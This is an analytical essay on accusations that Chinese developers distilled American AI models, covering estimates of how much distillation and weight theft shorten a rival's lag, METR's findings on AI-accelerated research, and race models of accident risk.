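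Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. The table uses the same average to estimate how much text the other companies obtained.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 220 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion |
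| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 billion |

Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into another model. By that standard, Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected plenty of material from Claude. DeepSeek probably could not have copied Claude's general abilities with the little it collected, though it may have obtained enough for a narrow purpose such as marking answers. It may also have relied more on other models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs.

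Anthropic competes with these companies, and it used its February disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It said it had traced the accounts using technical data, and had traced DeepSeek's to specific researchers. SCSP points out that outsiders have not verified Anthropic's counts.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in a joint advisory in September 2026. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another developer, StepFun. The agencies wrote that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' work and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also wrote that distillation had made development "significantly shorter", but gave no figure.

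### Do the dates fit?

The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. Most of the 12 did not exist when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 or R1 on 20 January 2025.

| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Before the original R1? | Before the updated R1 of 28 May 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
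| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | March 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | No | By six days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not the exact names of any OpenAI models. Eight of the 12 models came out too late to have helped train the original R1, and three of those came out in August or September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant "V3" to include later versions, such as V3.2 of December 2025, or may have listed every model DeepSeek ever queried. Despite these errors, DeepSeek could have copied GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But we cannot tell from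 the list how much American models helped the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. This is possible, but Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3. Epoch AI uses three months as a typical length for a new training run, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of training. Those stages can improve a model a good deal, but Moonshot must have built most of Kimi K3 before Fable 5 was public. The timing is not a problem for the Alibaba and StepFun lists, because the American models on them came out before or during the periods given.

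### How the companies and China replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on Anthropic's accusations in February. In September the Chinese government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). The warning did not address whether the companies did what Anthropic and the agencies allege.

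### How much compute does distillation save?

In April 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by using it more efficiently. The question applies to several Chinese companies. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Part of Epoch AI's evidence comes from a case of open distillation, in which DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives their size in active parameters, the numbers a model uses to produce each word. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

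| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA and AIME. The estimated savings in compute also vary widely between tests. To reach the same score without distillation, a developer would have needed several times as much initial training for GPQA, but hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. A saving measured on one test is therefore weak evidence of a model's general abilities.

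Epoch AI looked for broader evidence and found little. The open model Olmo 3 beat similar models after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the techniques behind it, so distillation cut the tokens needed by at most a factor of six in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they come from. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, they preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially of factual knowledge.

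Epoch AI guessed that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A small model cannot store all the knowledge in a large one. Strong reasoning also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer has to do for itself. And the leading companies can keep their best models private, so followers have to distill from weaker ones.

### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

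The NSA, CISA and FBI base their claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A company that collects 100 billion tokens must expect to benefit, but the scale of its effort doesn't show how much it benefits. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would need fewer experiments if they were mainly copying finished answers.

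Fedasiuk also thinks officials in Washington overestimate distillation. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and credits Moonshot with developing its own way of making many copies of a model work together. He expects stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that this lag is evidence of copying. Mahmood thinks independent research explains it less well than a cycle in which Chinese companies distil each new American model and release their own a few months later. Without distillation, he writes, the American lead might be far larger than seven months.

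But a steady lag can also come from a steady shortage of compute. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, both use equally good methods, and the effective compute of each grows 15-fold a year, the faster of the two rates used earlier for stolen methods. The follower's lag is then

ln(10) / ln(15) = 0.85 years

or about ten months. It stays at ten months for as long as the ratio does, even if the follower never copies an answer. Epoch AI's own weak guess is that the lag has been fairly stable because the gap in compute has been.

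The history of the gap does not fit the copying theory especially well either. On SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The gap was narrowest when R1 came out, before the agencies' earliest dates for campaigns by the other five companies, and it grew while those campaigns were under way. It might have grown more without them, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

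### Other ways to catch up

Reasoning models are the best example of rediscovery. Several developers, including DeepSeek, followed OpenAI's o1 within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. Once other researchers knew that the approach worked, they knew where to put their effort, much as governments that wanted an atomic bomb did after Hiroshima.

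A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information to go on. Mansfield found that details of new industrial products took somewhat longer to leak, about a year. DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models as well as rediscovering the reasoning method, so we can't tell from how quickly it developed R1 how much each contributed.

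Published research and hiring also help followers, but they help American companies too. American companies read Chinese papers and can study Chinese open-weight models. They also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living. Hiring therefore seems unlikely to explain why Chinese developers have stayed close, though a few well-chosen recruits could matter a great deal.

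Chinese developers may also have more compute than official sales suggest. China has received about 10 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and the United States 72 percent, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved another $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. If the true gap in compute is sevenfold rather than tenfold, the formula above gives a lag of about nine months.

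### Is there an estimate in months?

No one has published a sound estimate of how many months distillation has saved. The formula used earlier for stolen methods can convert Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving in compute into time, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Saving in compute | Time saved if the follower's compute is fixed | Time saved if its compute grows fivefold a year |
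|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 5 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 7 months |

These figures are probably too high, because they assume that distillation makes all of a developer's work cheaper, including the experiments, and improves every skill equally. The steady-lag formula suggests a smaller effect. It gives a lag of nine or ten months without copying, and the measured average is seven, which leaves two or three months for distillation and all other advantages combined. The result depends on the assumed growth rate. If effective compute grew tenfold a year instead of 15-fold, a tenfold gap in compute would give a lag of 12 months, and these advantages would account for five months.

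Copying may also have shortened the published lags on popular tests more than the lags in real use. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models do better on familiar tests than in general, which would fit CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

American companies' efforts to stop distillation could provide better evidence. If Chinese models fell further behind soon after losing access, the change would suggest roughly how much the access had helped. But Ahmed lists both a crackdown on distillation and export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers in late 2026. If both take effect at once, researchers will not be able to tell from a longer lag alone which one caused it.

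## How long can a lead in AI last if its secrets leak?

One theft shortens a lead in AI only for a while, but repeated thefts could keep a follower only a few months behind for as long as the thefts continue. Copying alone cannot put the follower ahead. How long the lead lasts depends mainly on how fast each side progresses on its own.

### How the lag changes after a theft

Suppose a leader makes one month's progress each month, and a follower working alone makes half as much. The follower's lag then grows by half a month every month. It is seven months behind when it steals the leader's latest model and methods, and it needs two months to put them to use. By then the leader has moved on by two months, so the lag is two months. After that,

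lag = d + (1 − r) × t

where d is the time the follower needs to put the stolen material to use, r is its own pace as a share of the leader's, and t is the number of months since the material came into use. With d = 2 and r = 0.5, the lag is back at seven months after ten.

If the follower steals new material every four months, its lag rises from two months to four, then drops back to two when the next batch is ready. The table gives the lag in months.

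| Months since the first theft | No theft | Weights only, once | Model and methods, once | Model and methods, every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 3 |

A follower that steals only the weights cannot improve on them, so its lag grows by a month each month. After 14 months its own research catches up with the stolen model, and the theft no longer helps. A follower that also has the methods reaches the leader's level in two months instead of 14 and can continue from there, so the theft saves it a year.

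A pace of one half is plausible for Chinese developers. scaling01's estimates of their lag and forward-looking gap imply a pace of slightly less than half. Parrack (2026) gets a similar figure from compute in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

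If Chinese developers moved at half the leader's pace, their lag should have grown by six months a year, but it hasn't. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Either Chinese developers move faster than half the leader's pace on their own, or they keep catching up through distillation, published research and other outside help.

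### What a follower needs to overtake

A copy is out of date by the time it is ready, so the follower in this model always stays at least two months behind. Soviet computer makers stayed seven to eight years behind IBM for the same reason.

A follower can pass the leader only by progressing faster, but theft can help it do so sooner. A follower that is seven months behind and progressing 25 percent faster would catch up in 28 months. One theft would cut that to ten months, including two months to put the stolen material to use.

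A slower follower could also pass the leader by combining stolen methods with discoveries of its own that the leader lacks. If it is two months behind after a theft and its own discoveries are worth three months of progress, it is a month ahead. It stays ahead only until the leader finds or copies those discoveries.

China could raise its pace by giving most of its chips to one developer. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give a single company enough compute to match the Americans. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much total compute as China. If five American companies split the American total equally, each would still have 1.8 times as much as a Chinese company that had all of China's. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so the Chinese company would progress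 at about three-quarters of the leader's pace. It would fall behind more slowly but still not overtake the leader, and nobody else in China would have chips to run AI models.

### When AI speeds up the leader's research

AI may already be making the leader faster. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied research at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

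The estimate is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test results, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it might help other developers speed up, but this also made it harder for outsiders to judge how fast Anthropic's lead was growing.

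Suppose the leader in the example doubles its pace and the follower, still seven months behind, does not. The table compares the capability gap in the two cases after a year without theft, measured in months of progress at the leader's old pace.

| Leader's pace | Lag after a year (months) | Gap in capability after a year (months of old progress) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 | 13 |
| Doubled | 13 | 25 |

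The lag is the same in both cases because the follower is still working through advances the leader made before speeding up. The lag starts to grow faster only after 14 months, when the follower reaches the point where the leader's pace doubled. Until then, anyone who looks only at the lag will miss the acceleration.

Lags based on public releases may hide an acceleration in AI progress for even longer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

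Regular theft would still work against a faster leader, but it would leave the follower further behind in capability. With a theft every four months, the lag would vary between two and five months instead of between two and four. The capability gap would equal four to ten months of progress at the old pace.

### Stolen models that do research

A thief could also use the stolen model to speed up its own research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's staff. Cotra reasons that overall progress comes from both better methods and more compute, so if only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

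Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI has to raise the output of that labour four to nine times to make progress two to three times as fast, because the required increase is the square of the speedup. Cotra guesses that the required increase is now about ten times, because easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up. Anthropic's employees have informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

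By the same rule, if a thief's researchers became ten times as productive but had no more chips for experiments, they would find better methods only about three times as fast (√10 ≈ 3.2).

If the theft doubled the follower's overall pace, the follower would still progress only half as fast as a leader that had also doubled its pace. The follower's lag would take ten months to grow back to seven months, compared with just under seven months if the stolen model did nothing for its research. The theft would help much more against rivals that had no such model. A poorly supplied follower could move well ahead of them without gaining on the leader.

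The leader might also build better models that speed up its research again, and the thief would then have to keep stealing to maintain even half the leader's pace. Nobody knows how far this acceleration can go. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. In a September interview, before METR published its assessment, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said that the companies' published data were not strong evidence that AI progress would soon sustain its own acceleration (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*).

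### When leaders keep their best models to themselves

A company can stop rivals from distilling its best model by not releasing it, but this makes the model's weights more valuable to a thief. Suppose the best internal model is eight months ahead of the best public one, and copying either takes two months. A rival that distils the public model is then ten months behind, while one that steals the internal model is two months behind.

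In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding security flaws. Parrack notes that OpenAI has cancelled a release. Lohn (2026) testified that month that China's motives to steal AI had been limited until recently but were growing because the leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity.

Whether keeping models internal lengthens a lead depends on security. Parrack writes that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. If a state can steal the weights, secrecy mostly holds back competitors that obey the law.

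### What happens if leaders slow down on purpose?

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. The usual objection is that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong that December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that whether China would overtake depends on the gap after a slowdown, which cannot be inferred from the current lag. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, people and data, and those that come from the United States.

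To quantify this division, suppose the follower stays seven months behind the leader, and a share of its progress slows whenever the leader slows. Suppose the leader then halves its pace or stops.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's pace | Time to catch up if the leader halves its pace | Time to catch up if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 months | 7 months |
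| Half | 28 months | 14 months |
| Four-fifths | 70 months | 35 months |
| All | Never | Never |

The follower might catch up sooner than this, because it would start with seven months of the leader's work still to copy. It could keep copying at its old speed until it had almost caught up, but to go further it would have to rely on its own research. A follower that depends heavily on copying might therefore get close during a pause but fail to pass the leader.

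Some of what Chinese developers get from the United States doesn't depend on the pace of American research. If that research slowed down, smuggled chips would be just as useful, and so would staff who had returned from American companies, at least until their knowledge went out of date.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests on similar grounds that the United States might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. It acknowledges that the evidence is thin and proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from American models. Without that measurement, we cannot tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

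Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead because its main advantage is in compute. American companies could match China's pace of research with part of their chips and use the rest for safety, security and ordinary customers. He adds that a slowdown would give them time to protect their secrets.

But a slowdown also keeps stolen material useful for longer. If the leader halves its pace, a follower that can manage half the leader's original pace on its own stops falling behind. A single theft could then keep it close to the leader until the slowdown ends. American companies would therefore do better to secure their models before slowing down.

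### Can security and chip controls hold a lead?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, cut off China's access to foreign data centres and disrupted distillation. The company expects compute to reinforce the lead, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods. It cites an analysis which found that Huawei produces a tiny fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and that this fraction would halve in 2027.

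How ambitious this goal is depends on what "lead" means. If it means the lag, the lag would have to grow by about 0.85 months every month to go from seven months in May 2026 to 24 at the start of 2028. Chinese developers would have to slow to about 15 percent of the American pace. But the paper also says that China would not match American models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which describes a forward-looking gap. If Chinese developers move at half the American pace, a seven-month lag already means a forward-looking gap of 14 months.

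Critics doubt that such a lead would last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its chip controls. Anthropic can reply that smuggling and distillation weakened them, though this also shows how hard the controls are to enforce. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* expects China to reach advanced AI "probably within a handful of years" whatever the United States does. That forecast is compatible with Anthropic's position, which calls for a lead when the most powerful systems first appear rather than a permanent lead.

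Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to catch up in chip production over about ten years. Under the plan, smuggling and theft would keep the gap at one to two years until then, instead of four to five. Recent measurements put the gap well below the one-to-two-year range. On this view, America's compute advantage is also temporary but would last longer than a lead of a few months in model quality.

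### Would leaks prevent one country from dominating?

Some people welcome leaks because they keep any one power from getting too far ahead. Theodore Hall made a version of this argument when he offered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1944. He said the Soviet Union ought to know about the bomb and keep up with the work, since other countries could not be made to give it up. A country with far better AI than its rivals might be able to disable their weapons or dictate terms to them, and a rival that saw this coming might attack first. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that some of its AI executives want.

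However, similar models do not give countries similar power. Parrack estimates that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Leaks would also do little for countries that have neither the spies to obtain the secrets nor the chips to use them. Leaks would be more likely to produce two strong AI powers than a balance of power among many countries.

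### Do narrow leads make accidents more likely?

Anthropic warns that close competition would push companies to release models without adequate safety testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. Aschenbrenner similarly argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that "every month of lead will matter for safety".

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this concern mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing.

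Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It prefers this to losing if s − Δ > s(1 − e), that is, if s > Δ/e. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore Δ/e, capped at 1.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster with full enmity (e = 1) | Chance of disaster with half the enmity (e = 0.5) |
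|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

These percentages illustrate the model's logic and are not forecasts. In the model, a theft that halves the leader's advantage makes a disaster more likely, and the risk rises further if discovery of the theft increases enmity. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Spying could therefore add to the risk even if a rival learned only how far the leader had got.

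Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a partly contrary conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that a close race is not always the most dangerous. A country far behind may have more reason to take safety risks, since careful work would leave it in second place anyway. If so, a leak that let it catch up could make it more cautious and the leader less cautious, so total risk could rise or fall. The argument that spying creates enmity does not depend on the size of the lead, so it is a stronger reason to expect theft to make accidents more likely.

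### How far does the comparison with the atomic bomb hold?

A shortage of compute can limit the use of stolen AI secrets, much as a shortage of plutonium held back the Soviet bomb project. Soviet physicists had the American design in 1945 but had to wait until 1949 for enough plutonium to use it. A country that steals the best AI model needs chips to run it, and more chips to improve on it.

Leaks can also weaken controls on materials, as they did with the atomic bomb. Groves tried to keep the Soviets from getting good uranium ore, but the stolen plutonium design helped them build a bomb from the poor ore they had. Stolen AI methods could similarly help a country do more with the few chips it can get under export controls.

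Compute differs from plutonium in some ways that help the follower. A bomb uses up its plutonium, while a chip can run one model after another until it wears out or becomes obsolete. Chips can also be used remotely. Anthropic says that Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, because American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use.

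Software is also much easier and faster to copy than a bomb. Soviet scientists spent years testing and manufacturing a weapon from incomplete plans, but a stolen file of weights is identical to the original, and the thief can make as many copies as it likes. The delay therefore depends even more on whether the thief has enough computing power.

The greatest difference is that an AI model loses much of its value once rivals have a better one, whereas an atomic bomb did not. A copy of the 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, or today, so the Soviet Union gained something lasting when it caught up. The hydrogen bomb is a closer comparison to AI, since the Americans moved on to it and the Soviets needed another three years to follow.

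Asia Society points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, but also that advanced AI would not be "a static superweapon". That difference makes the nuclear case weaker evidence about AI. The Soviets ended the monopoly by reaching a fixed target, whereas a leader in AI can stay ahead as long as it keeps improving faster than its rivals can copy.

For some purposes, a rival in AI also needs only to reach a fixed level of ability. A model that can break into a particular power grid remains dangerous until someone repairs the grid's defences. A leader that stayed six months ahead in general ability might therefore have only six months to repair such weaknesses before a rival could exploit them. If the rival stole the model, that time could shrink to the few weeks it needed to get the model running.
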